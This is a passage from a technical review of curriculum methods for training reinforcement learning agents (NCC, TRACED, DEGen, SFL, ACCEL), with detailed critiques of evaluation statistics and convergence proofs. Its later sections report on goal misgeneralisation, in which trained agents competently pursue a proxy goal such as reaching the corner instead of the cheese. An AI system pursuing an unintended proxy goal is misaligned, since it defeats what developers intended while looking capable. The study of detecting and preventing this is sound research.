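On every robot except Spot, the methods in the top group for CVaR at 25% on mild levels are all in the top group for the mean too. So the methods with the best averages don't get them by doing worse on the hardest quarter of levels. On Barkour, the same five methods lead on both measures, and CVaR is 7 to 12 points below the mean for every method, which shows that the levels ranked as hardest were in fact harder. But a quarter of the levels is a wide tail, and in the 2024 test the gaps between methods appeared at much smaller values of α.

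The tail scores on W01-TEK's mild levels add almost no information to the mean scores. DR has a mean of 84.5% and a CVaR of 84.6%. A true CVaR can never exceed the mean, but the reported CVaR does for seven of the 14 methods. This is probably because DR agents fail 12.7% of episodes even on flat ground, and mild terrain raises this only to 15.5%. If most failures have little to do with the terrain, the levels that look worst after four episodes are largely those with unlucky commands, and the agent does about as well as usual on them in the next four.

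Real differences between levels could still not show up in such a score. Suppose the true success rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 84.5% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The true CVaR at 25% would be about 80.7%, but ranking the levels on four episodes would give an estimate of about 83.9%. That estimate is 0.6 points below the mean, a gap about as large as the chance error in one seed's score.

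At full difficulty, W01-TEK agents differ more from level to level, and here the tail separates two methods that the mean does not:

| W01-TEK, full difficulty | Mean | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain-CL | 43.5% ± 1.6 | 24.6% ± 0.7 |
| ACCEL-SFL | 40.5% ± 1.5 | 23.6% ± 1.9 |
| SFL | 40.3% ± 1.1 | 18.3% ± 0.8 |
| DR | 36.0% ± 2.0 | 16.0% ± 1.3 |

The ± values are standard deviations over seeds. SFL and ACCEL-SFL have nearly the same mean, but ACCEL-SFL's CVaR is 5.3 points higher, much more than the variation between seeds would explain. Both methods replay levels with high learnability, but SFL draws them at full difficulty, while ACCEL-SFL builds them up from easy ones. Ranking on four episodes tends to make both CVaR scores too high, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

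On Go2 and Barkour, the highest CVaR scores at full difficulty are 2.1% and 2.3%, but they don't measure performance on the worst quarter of levels. Terrain-CL agents succeed in 5.0% of episodes on Barkour, an average of 0.2 successes per level in a pass of four episodes, so at least 80% of levels have no success in that pass. The levels chosen as the worst 25% all come from this tied group, and the choice among them depends on how the code breaks ties.

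### When no agent succeeds

A path search can't determine whether a particular robot could cross a particular piece of rough ground, so Gilewicz and colleagues use the trained agents to decide which levels are solvable. Each robot has 70 agents, from 14 methods with five seeds each. A level counts as solvable for a robot if any of its agents succeeds in at least one episode of a pass, so one success in 280 attempts is enough.

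Comparing the scores on all full-difficulty levels with those on the solvable ones implies that roughly 98% of levels pass this test on W01-TEK, 89% on Go1, 57% on Barkour and 51% on Go2. Some of the excluded levels may be physically impossible. Others may be crossable by a better-trained agent, and those are residual failures shared by every method in the study. The solvable score leaves them out, so it counts a method's failures only where another method succeeds and misses any weakness that all 14 share.

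This definition also makes a method's score depend on which other agents are tested. Adding a much stronger method would make more levels count as solvable, and the existing methods' scores on the solvable set would probably fall even though their agents had not changed. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore compare methods on this measure only if they were tested on the same robot.

### How a failed run can put a method in the top group

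PAIRED+BiBC has the lowest mean of all 14 methods on W01-TEK's mild levels, at 70.3%, yet it belongs to the top group. DR-easy, at 90.2%, does not. The explanation lies in the test of significance, Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its estimated uncertainty:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/5}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a method's mean over its five seeds and $s$ its standard deviation. The best method, ACCEL-grow, has 91.2 ± 0.4%. DR-easy has 90.2 ± 0.7%, which gives $t \approx 2.8$ and exceeds the threshold of about 2.4, so a difference of one point excludes it. PAIRED+BiBC has 70.3 ± 26.4%. Its difference of 21 points gives $t \approx 1.8$, below its threshold of 2.8, and the method stays in.

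The wide spread probably comes from a single failed run. On rough ground, PAIRED+BiBC's agents manage bumps of 8.0 ± 4.5 cm, which is exactly what four agents reaching the 10 cm limit and one failing at every size would give. A mean of 70.3% with that spread fits four agents at about 82% and one at about 23%. Four agents at 82% would probably not have been in the top group, since ordinary PAIRED is excluded at 81.7 ± 2.0%. PAIRED+BiBC is also in the top group on W01-TEK at $d = 0.5$ and at full difficulty, despite having the lowest mean in both cases, so three of its seven top-group memberships are of this kind.

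Failed runs are most common on Go2, where some agents never learn to walk. On Go2's mild levels, SFL is in the top group with 22.0 ± 10.5%, while DR-mixed is not, with 25.9 ± 1.6%. DR-mixed is still the safer choice of the two for a developer who plans to train only one agent, because its standard deviation on mild levels and the held-out suite is at most 2.8 points on every robot.

Gilewicz and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests. The 20 top groups involve 260 comparisons with a leader, and each leader ranks first partly by luck, so some exclusions are probably due to chance. The 20 groups also aren't independent evidence, because the same five agents per method produce all four results on a robot. A count of 13 against 11 is weak evidence that Terrain-CL is better than ACCEL.

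The preprint also reports a summary that reflects the size of the differences between methods. It rescales each robot's scores so that the worst method has 0 and the best has 1, then takes the interquartile mean over all robots and seeds. On the held-out suite, Terrain-CL scores 0.89, ACCEL 0.87, PAIRED+Evo 0.86 and SFL 0.84, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. DR scores 0.33. PLR⊥ scores 0.69 although it is in no top group, and PAIRED+BiBC has the lowest score, 0.28, although it is in seven. However, the interquartile mean tends to leave out failed runs.

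### Scores and budgets behind the SFL result

In this benchmark, SFL and PLR⊥ differ only in the score they use, so they allow a direct comparison between learnability and PVL. On mild levels, PLR⊥ is ahead by 0.6 to 2.4 points on W01-TEK, Go1, Go2 and Barkour. On Barkour's held-out suite, SFL is clearly ahead, with 45.2% against 37.0%. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, replacing the regret estimate with learnability improved the older methods.

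The difference may have been narrowed partly because the value function receives a 5 × 5 grid of ground heights during training that the agent doesn't get. This should make the value function's predictions, and therefore PVL, more reliable than in JaxNav, where much of the map was hidden.

The random commands may also have made learnability a worse guide for choosing training levels. Some training commands are too slow for the robot to cover the required distance, so even a perfect agent would fail part of the time. If it succeeds 65% of the time on a level it has mastered, the level's learnability stays at about 0.23, near the maximum, and SFL could keep replaying it.

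The same number of simulation steps also gives some curricula less training than others. PLR⊥, SFL and the ACCEL variants use a fifth to a quarter of their steps to score levels without updating the agent. On Go1, ACCEL uses 786 million of its billion steps for learning, while DR uses them all. PAIRED and its variants simulate twice as many steps and take nearly twice as long, because only the protagonist's steps count towards the limit.

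This matters most on Go1 and Barkour, where success rates were still rising after a billion steps. A method that learns slowly at first could overtake the highest-ranked methods with more training, so the rankings on these two robots apply only to this amount of training. On W01-TEK, all agents except those trained with PAIRED+BiBC had stopped improving after about 100 million of their 300 million steps. All 350 runs together took 306 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, less than an hour each on average, so longer training and more than five seeds would both be feasible.

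## Newer training methods and the tests behind their claims

Three 2025 papers proposed new ways to choose or build training levels, and each reported better agents than earlier methods produce. Monette and colleagues gave a convergence proof for their method, NCC (nonconvex-concave optimisation), and measured CVaR in three environments. TRACED, a new way of scoring levels in ACCEL, was evaluated on CVaR in one small additional experiment. Mead and colleagues introduced a level generator, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), and a regret estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), but reported only average success on hand-designed levels.

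### How the methods choose or build levels

NCC keeps a store of 4,000 levels and a probability of training on each one. PLR sets such probabilities with a fixed rule, whereas NCC learns them. In each round, the algorithm:

1. draws training levels according to the current probabilities;
2. scores every level in the store with the current agent;
3. updates the agent on the drawn levels;
4. shifts probability towards the levels with high scores.

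In most experiments it also scores new random levels and swaps the best of them for low-scoring ones in the store. With regret as the score, the agent and the teacher play the game

$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\; f(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, s_i(x) + \tau H(y),$$

where $x$ stands for the agent's network weights, $y_i$ for the probability of level $i$ and $s_i$ for its regret. The entropy $H(y)$ is largest when all levels are equally likely, so it stops the teacher from training the agent on a single level. For fixed regrets, the best choice for the teacher is $y_i \propto e^{s_i/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.032$, the value for regret in Minigrid, a level with 0.1 more regret than another would be about 23 times as likely.

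NCC can also use learnability as its score. For tasks with graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues had suggested measuring learnability by the variance of the return. Monette and colleagues found that variance can also be high on levels where agents do very poorly. They therefore multiply the standard deviation of a level's returns by a bell curve that peaks at the agent's average return over all stored levels.

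*TRACED* keeps ACCEL's cycle of replaying and editing levels but replaces its score. A second network learns to predict the agent's next observation, and a level's difficulty is

$$D = \text{PVL} + a \cdot \text{ATPL},$$

where ATPL (average transition-prediction loss) is that network's average error and $a$ is a weight. A solvable maze that the agent never solves can have a PVL of zero, but it can still get a high priority if its observations are hard to predict. So can an unsolvable maze, because the prediction error doesn't depend on whether the goal is reachable.

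The method then adds a bonus, called co-learnability, for levels that seem to help the agent on other levels:

$$CL_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(D_j^{\text{before}} - D_j^{\text{after}}\right).$$

The sum covers the $n$ levels that the agent replays in the round after it trains on level $i$, and the bonus is the average fall in their recorded difficulty. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $i$, so all the levels in a batch get the same bonus. TRACED ranks levels by difficulty plus weighted co-learnability and replays them with probability inversely proportional to rank.

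The paper also tries to prove that adding ATPL gives a tighter worst-case bound on the error in estimating regret, but the proof has a gap. It shows that errors in the prediction network can distort the regret estimate by at most a multiple of ATPL, then assumes the distortion equals that limit. If the network mispredicts a wall that doesn't affect how well the agent is likely to do, the distortion is zero and adding ATPL makes the estimate worse. The support for the score therefore has to come from the experiments.

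DEGen builds a maze while the agent explores it. The maze starts empty, and whenever new squares come into the agent's 5 × 5 view, the teacher must fill them before the agent can move. DEGen rewards each teacher action with the part of the score that comes from the agent's next few steps, so the teacher can learn which squares caused trouble. A teacher that builds the whole maze in advance receives one reward at the end, which also covers walls the agent never saw.

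The score for those steps is MNA. Let $R_{t,m}$ be the return the agent expects from step $t$ onwards, judged $m$ steps later from the rewards it has collected and its new prediction:

$$R_{t,m} = \sum_{k=t}^{t+m-1}\gamma^{k-t}r_k + \gamma^m V(s_{t+m}), \qquad G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le m \le n} R_{t,m} - R_{t,n}.$$

$G_t^{(n)}$ is the drop from the agent's best expectation within $n$ steps to its expectation at the end of them. MNA averages this drop over $n$, with less weight on longer spans, and over the episode:

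$$\text{MNA} = C \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\lambda^n G_t^{(n)}.$$

Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.8 at a junction, takes a wrong turn, and expects 0.2 three steps later. Ignoring discounting, the drop is 0.6. PVL is zero for this event because it ignores outcomes worse than predicted. If the expectation instead rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8, PVL is positive and the drop is zero.

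The factor $C$ is 0 if the agent has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Without it, overoptimistic predictions could give impossible levels high scores. But $C$ also sets the score to 0 for every solvable level on which the agent has always failed, so MNA misses these levels, as MaxMC and learnability do.

### What each paper measured

| | NCC | TRACED | DEGen and MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail score | CVaR in Minigrid, XLand-Minigrid and Craftax | CVaR in multi-robot JaxNav only | None |
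| Mean on random levels | Yes | In JaxNav | None |
| Mean on hand-designed levels | Minigrid mazes | Main mazes and walking terrains, some of them generated | 8 mazes, 8 mazes with a key, 20 Sokoban puzzles |
| Training seeds | 10 | 10 in mazes, 5 on terrain, 3 in JaxNav | 8 |
| SFL as a baseline | In all three environments | In JaxNav only | In 13 × 13 mazes and Sokoban |
| Equal compute with SFL | No | Equal updates, no running times given | No, equal updates only |

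None of the three papers tests either of the other two new methods.

Only NCC's claim directly concerns residual failures. In Minigrid, Monette and colleagues report that NCC with regret strongly outperformed every other method on CVaR, while the learning curves on hand-designed mazes overlapped considerably. They published the scores as plots. As in the 2024 study, the methods differed more in the tail than on the usual test mazes.

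The result depends on exact regret, which is available in Minigrid but not in most tasks. Exact regret stays high on a solvable maze that the agent has never solved. This may explain part of the lead, but not all of it, because Monette and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave PLR exact regret. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC did much better than earlier methods only when it used learnability as its score.

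Differences in compute and training settings make the size of NCC's advantage uncertain. A Minigrid run took about 62 minutes with NCC and regret, compared with 28 for SFL, and the NCC runs used a newer type of graphics card. NCC also used a different optimiser and a learning rate four times as high. Compute is less of a concern for the XLand-Minigrid result, since NCC took about 3.5 hours and SFL 9.3. Monette and colleagues left out JaxNav, where SFL's lead had been clearest, because single-robot results were close to the maximum and using several robots made training harder for other reasons.

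TRACED's main claim is about average success and speed of learning. It matched SFL on CVaR in the JaxNav experiment, but training stopped after 4,550 updates, a fifth of the number in the 2024 study. This result, from three seeds, is evidence that the two methods perform similarly early in training, but it doesn't show which failures would remain after a full run.

Mead and colleagues also measured averages, but their mazes test a particular weakness. Each test maze requires the agent to fetch a key and unlock a door, which few random training mazes require. A low average on these mazes shows that an agent fails on a rare kind of level, although it doesn't show how the agent performs on the worst levels of that kind.

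### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Earlier guarantees for UED applied only if training reached an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues prove that NCC reaches a certain kind of stopping point when the score is regret or negative return. The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of levels, bounded rewards and episode lengths, a smooth policy that always gives every action some chance, and a minimum probability for every level. Under these conditions, the algorithm finds a policy for which

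$$\left\|\nabla_x \max_y f(x,y)\right\| < \varepsilon.$$

Small changes to such a policy's network can reduce the score only slightly, even if the teacher responds with its best choice of probabilities. The guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

A small gradient doesn't imply a small regret. Suppose an agent trains on a single level and its success rate is $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its regret is $1-p$, and the gradient with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)$. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a regret of 0.999 and a gradient of about 0.001, so it meets the condition for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The theorem therefore allows an agent to fail almost every time on a solvable level.

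Even a policy that minimised the objective perfectly might not have the smallest worst-case regret, because the entropy term spreads the teacher's probability over many levels. If we ignore the minimum probability per level, the policy's largest regret could exceed the best achievable by up to $\tau \ln N$. With 4,000 levels and $\tau = 0.032$, that is about 0.27, on a scale where complete failure gives a regret of at most 1. The theorem also covers only the stored levels, out of more than 10⁴⁰ possible mazes.

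The theorem's bound on the number of training steps is also far too large to be practical. It grows with $\ell^3/(\tau\varepsilon^4)$, where $\ell$ measures how sharply the objective can curve. For episodes of 250 steps, a minimum action probability of 1%, a maximum return of 1 and smoothness constants of 1, the formula for $\ell$ gives about 2 × 10⁷. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is more than 10²⁷ updates, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Such worst-case bounds are often very loose, so this one is a poor guide to how long training takes.

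The algorithm in the main experiments also departs from the theorem's conditions, because following them made performance worse. It usually replaces levels in the store during training and uses a standard reinforcement learning method instead of the simple gradient steps in the proof. The theorem does not cover runs that use learnability, and in XLand-Minigrid the entropy weight was zero, which removes the property the proof relies on. The CVaR results are therefore better evidence than the theorem about residual failures.

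### How the averages hide weak levels

TRACED's main maze results come from 12 test mazes. One of the baselines, ADD, generates levels with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) guided by estimated regret. The "lowest maze" rows below give each method's average success rate on the maze where it did worst.

| | DR | PLR⊥ | ADD | ACCEL | TRACED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 10,000 updates | 23% | 45% | 28% | 54% | 66% |
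| Mean, 20,000 updates | 41% | 65% | 55% | 60% | – |
| Lowest maze, 10,000 updates | 2% | 13% | 0% | 37% | 43% |
| Lowest maze, 20,000 updates | 10% | 32% | 18% | 22% | – |

With 10,000 updates, TRACED matches the mean that PLR⊥ reaches with 20,000, and its lowest score is higher. Its researchers did not report results at 20,000 updates because success rates fluctuated after peaking in single longer runs of TRACED and ACCEL. The table therefore can't show whether TRACED keeps its advantage with longer training.

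In a further test with twice as many parallel simulations, TRACED's mean success rate rose to 72%, but its rate fell to 10% on the SmallCorridor maze and 16% on LargeCorridor. ACCEL had a mean of 54% but scored 27% and 36% on those mazes. The uncertainty on the corridor scores is large, but TRACED's higher mean clearly didn't come from improving on the mazes where it did worst.

The walking results also average over easy and hard terrain. Agents trained with TRACED succeed in 36% of attempts on average across six terrains, compared with 29% for ACCEL after the same number of updates. The TRACED average includes 100% on nearly flat ground and 65% on rough ground, but 18% on stumps, 3% on stairs and 2% on pits.

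It is also unclear which part of the new score helps. One set of experiments sets the weight of each term to zero, and another removes each term. These changes should be equivalent, but without the prediction error, the mean over the 12 mazes is 60% in one set and 40% in the other. Without co-learnability, it is 50% and 65%. The term that matters more therefore differs between the two sets, which suggests that results vary widely between training runs.

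Many of these agents might improve with more training, so a failure after a short run may only mean that the agent hasn't learned the skill yet. After 20,000 updates, or about 82 million steps, DR solved a maze of 16 rooms in 51% of attempts. Mead and colleagues trained DR for 30,000 much larger updates, about 3.9 billion steps, and it solved their 16-room maze every time.

### Do regret estimates miss the hard levels?

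Mead and colleagues argue that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. To test this, they added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, so a curriculum has to find the few mazes where the door blocks the only route. They also trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto storage squares. The table shows mean success rates on the hand-designed levels:

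| Method and score | Standard mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL, learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

The results for mazes with a key support the first part of the argument. PLR with either older estimate does worse than training on random mazes, while PLR with MNA does much better. This evidence is indirect because it compares the trained agents rather than the share of key-requiring mazes each score selected. How a method produces new levels also matters, since MaxMC works far better with ACCEL's edits than with PLR's random mazes.

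MNA isn't a better estimate than MaxMC in every environment. In Sokoban, replacing MaxMC with MNA lowers ACCEL's success rate from 51% to 21%. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when many of the solvable random levels are already difficult. Four of the 20 puzzles went unsolved in every attempt by every method, including those with higher average success rates.

To test the effect of size, Mead and colleagues trained agents on larger mazes with a key and tested them on the same hand-designed mazes as before. Each cell gives the mean over the eight test mazes, followed by the score on the lowest one:

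| Training mazes | PLR with MNA | ACCEL with MNA | DEGen with MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 84%, 46% | 90%, 75% | 93%, 63% |
| 17 × 17 | 77%, 29% | 57%, 19% | 78%, 23% |
| 21 × 21 | 43%, 21% | 31%, 0% | 80%, 39% |

The 13 × 13 agents had twice as many updates as the others, so the last two rows give the fairest comparison of sizes. PLR and ACCEL get much worse as the mazes grow, while DEGen doesn't. This supports the claim that random generation and editing find useful levels less often when mazes are larger, and that a trained generator can help. The comparison doesn't test whether older regret estimates get worse with size, because all three methods used MNA. Mead and colleagues didn't run SFL on the larger mazes.

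The lowest scores also show weaknesses that DEGen's leading averages obscure. At 17 × 17, DEGen and PLR have nearly the same mean, but on one branching maze DEGen succeeds in 23% of attempts and PLR in 69%. DEGen is also slow to train. On the 13 × 13 mazes with a key, a run took about 26 hours, compared with 11 for SFL, 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL, so the faster methods could have done much more training in the same time.

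## A rare class of levels that exposes a wrongly learned goal

The key mazes that Mead and colleagues used test a skill that random training mazes seldom require. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) also tested agents on a rare class of levels, but to find agents that navigate a maze well and still go to the wrong place. Regret-based training usually prevented this failure when the levels that reveal it were too rare for DR to learn from, but in one environment a regret-based method did worse than DR.

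### Two goals that agree in training

In the task Cheese in the Corner, a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same moves and the same reward. If the agent has learned to go to the corner, it will ignore cheese placed elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developer did not intend. Going to the corner is called the proxy goal.

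The task is based on an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agent still went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network with this fault and found that it ignored the cheese in some mazes but went to it in others.

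Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether they can separate the two goals. Let $U_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected return under the true goal, as before, and $\tilde U_\theta(\pi)$ the expected return under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi \tilde U_\theta(\pi) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi U_\theta(\pi).$$

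A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret greater than $C$ under the true goal. Most levels with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing. One exception is a level where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, because every policy then earns zero reward and so has zero regret.

### Why a good average allows the wrong goal

Suppose a share $\rho$ of training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average return therefore falls short of the best possible by at most

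$$(1-\rho)\cdot 0 + \rho\cdot 1 = \rho.$$

Training never optimises perfectly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues model it as finding some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\rho \le \varepsilon$, the policy that pursues the proxy meets this standard. If a share $\beta$ of levels in deployment are $C$-distinguishing, this policy can lose more than $\beta C$ on average. The theorem shows that training may produce such a policy, but not how likely this is.

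For minimax regret, the corresponding result doesn't depend on $\rho$. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal on every level and the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and hence on average over any mix of levels:

$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{deployment}}\left[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

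If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and one level in a thousand is a distinguishing level, an agent can fail every distinguishing level and still meet the average-return criterion. The minimax-regret criterion allows it to lose no more than 0.01 on any of them.

But the second criterion is much harder to meet, because the agent must be nearly optimal on every level. The proof assumes a teacher that can find the highest-regret level anywhere in the level space, including levels the training generator never produces. If the teacher only comes close, the guarantee weakens by the amount it falls short. The reward must also be correct on distinguishing levels, which are the unusual cases where a developer is most likely to have specified it badly. If the agent sees only part of the level, the irreducible regret that Beukman and colleagues describe can weaken the guarantee further.

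### The three tasks and the training methods

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three environments:

| Environment | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
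| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns the agent a reward of 1 and uses up a key. Collecting every key is a sensible strategy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

The researchers drew between 0.001% and 10% of training levels from the distinguishing generator, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained agents with DR, PLR⊥ and ACCEL. ACCEL's edits could change walls and starting positions but could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, the edits never moved the cheese.

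PLR⊥ and ACCEL each used two regret estimates. The first is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus its current average return. The second, an oracle, replaces that highest return with the best possible one. Calculating the best possible return requires finding a shortest path in the cheese tasks and comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection in Keys and Chests.

After training, each agent played 256 distinguishing levels and 256 usual ones. The usual levels were necessary because an agent that can't navigate would also do badly on distinguishing levels. The researchers also measured how well each agent did at the proxy goal on the distinguishing levels. Low true return, high proxy return and good performance on usual levels together indicate a wrong goal. In Keys and Chests, they counted the keys each agent carried, since more than three are useless when there are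 only three chests.

### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

The scores appear as charts, but the text gives approximate thresholds. DR pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels when these made up less than about 10% of training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or less than about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Even then, it still did well on usual levels.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with oracle regret was the most robust and did well in all three environments at every share above zero. If each of the 256 parallel simulations receives a new level every 128 steps, 200 million steps of DR cover about 1.6 million levels. At the lowest share, only about 16 of those come from the distinguishing generator.

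ACCEL can work with so few distinguishing levels because an agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on them. The algorithm stores these levels and makes edited copies, and in Cheese in the Corner each copy still has the cheese away from the corner. A second version of ACCEL turned each edited level back into a usual one with probability $1-\rho$ and did worse, which supports this explanation. A third version could place the cheese anywhere, and it prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the training generator produced no distinguishing levels. The standard methods failed in that case because they had no such levels to copy.

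More training doesn't fully make up for DR's disadvantage. In the cheese tasks, regret-based runs took about 80 minutes and DR runs about 40, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended DR from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish. When the rare levels made up 0.1% of the training distribution, DR gradually stopped misgeneralising. At lower shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had after 200 million steps. This test used three seeds.

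The thresholds also depend on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marks the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When each was marked once, even DR was fairly robust at small shares. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also found that prominent features affect which goal an agent learns. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then offered them pairs of objects. The agents' choices usually depended more on shape than on colour. DR's threshold of 1% or 10% is therefore specific to these tasks and inputs, and it could change considerably if the input represented the objects differently.

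### Where regret-based training failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than DR when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own results. With this estimate, neither ACCEL nor PLR⊥ increased the share of distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that chests are scarce on those levels, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck and show that such a return is possible.

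Suppose that on one of the rare levels the agent spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one of three chests every time. Its highest and average returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about 2. On a usual level where it opens two chests half the time and three the other half, its highest return is 3 and its average is 2.5, so the estimated regret is 0.5. The teacher would therefore choose the usual level. ACCEL would then make copies of that level, which may be why it did worse than PLR⊥ here.

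The oracle avoids this problem, but a developer can rarely compute the best return in a realistic task. The experiments did not include SFL. It would also tend to skip most distinguishing levels in the cheese tasks, because an agent that always goes to the corner never succeeds on most of them. SFL could still select some of these levels for training if the agent occasionally succeeded, for example by finding the cheese on the way to the corner.

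### Training on the levels with the lowest return

As a control, Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the teacher's score from regret to negative return, so the teacher chose the levels where the agent earned least. They tried this with PLR⊥ and two versions of ACCEL in two environments, Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. The agents failed on both classes of level, so they lacked ability and had not just learned the wrong goal.

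The stores of training levels quickly filled with levels on which the agent earned nothing. The researchers hypothesize that the agent never received a reward on these levels and so had no training signal. For most values of $\rho$ in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of levels from the usual generator. This is the sealed-maze problem, which regret avoids in theory.

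The control doesn't show that low return is a bad way to score levels when every level is solvable. In that case, the best possible return in the cheese tasks is always close to 1, so the level with the lowest return also has nearly the highest regret. Even so, an agent that hasn't yet earned any reward on such a level would have little to learn from.

### What the mean and CVaR would show

Suppose 0.1% of solvable levels are distinguishing and an agent fails all of them. If its success rate on the other levels is $m$, its mean success rate is $0.999m$. An agent with the same $m$ that solved every distinguishing level would have a mean of $0.999m + 0.001$, so learning the wrong goal lowers the mean success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If an agent's mean is about 95%, testing it for one episode on each of 10,000 random levels gives a standard error of about 0.22 points, more than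 twice that difference.

CVaR magnifies the failure by averaging over fewer levels. If the agent solves everything else, its true score at a cut-off α no smaller than $\rho$ is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = 1 - \frac{\rho}{\alpha},$$

and at a smaller cut-off it is zero. The table applies this to the range of shares used in the training experiments:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Expected number among 10,000 | Mean | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 1% |
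|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 99.999% | 99.98% | 99.9% |

The success rate on distinguishing levels alone is 0% in every row. When these levels make up about 1% of all levels, CVaR at 1% makes the failure obvious. When they make up 0.1%, CVaR drops by ten points, which is still noticeable if the agent is otherwise perfect. In the last row, a random sample of 10,000 levels would contain no distinguishing level about 90% of the time, and no score calculated from such a sample could reveal the problem.

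Ordinary failures can hide this rare class of levels even when the sample contains it. If the agent always fails on 2% of the usual levels because they are hard, its CVaR at 1% is zero whichever goal it has learned. If it succeeds half the time on its worst usual levels, failing the 0.1% of levels that distinguish the goals lowers CVaR at 1% only from 50% to 45%. Unsolvable levels would also hide the class, and about 18% of the corner levels have no route to the cheese.

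The selected levels can be more informative than the score. Among the worst 1% of levels for the otherwise perfect agent, one in ten would have the cheese away from the corner, compared with one in a thousand overall. An evaluator who looked at those levels might notice the pattern and test it directly.

### Testing the class directly

A direct test needs far fewer levels than random sampling from the training generator. If 0.1% of that generator's levels are distinguishing, an evaluator would have to draw about 256,000 to obtain 256 distinguishing ones, and at 0.001%, about 25.6 million. A generator that always places the cheese independently of the corner supplies them almost immediately, even when the training generator produces none.

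The average over the class can still hide failures within it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions, testing one agent per training setting. Agents trained with more advanced methods generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some still failed at particular positions. An evaluator could report CVaR within the class to show these failures.

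Even limited variation in the class during training can help. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents played CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the far right. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly placed the cheese in a small region around the corner on the rare distinguishing levels. Agents trained with regret-based methods sometimes learned the right goal from these levels, while agents trained with DR did badly for every size of region.

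All of these tests depend on someone suspecting that the agent learned the proxy goal. An evaluator who never considered that the agent might be heading for the corner instead of the cheese would have no reason to build a generator that moves the cheese, and would have to search for the failure instead.

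## Searching for the failures of a trained agent

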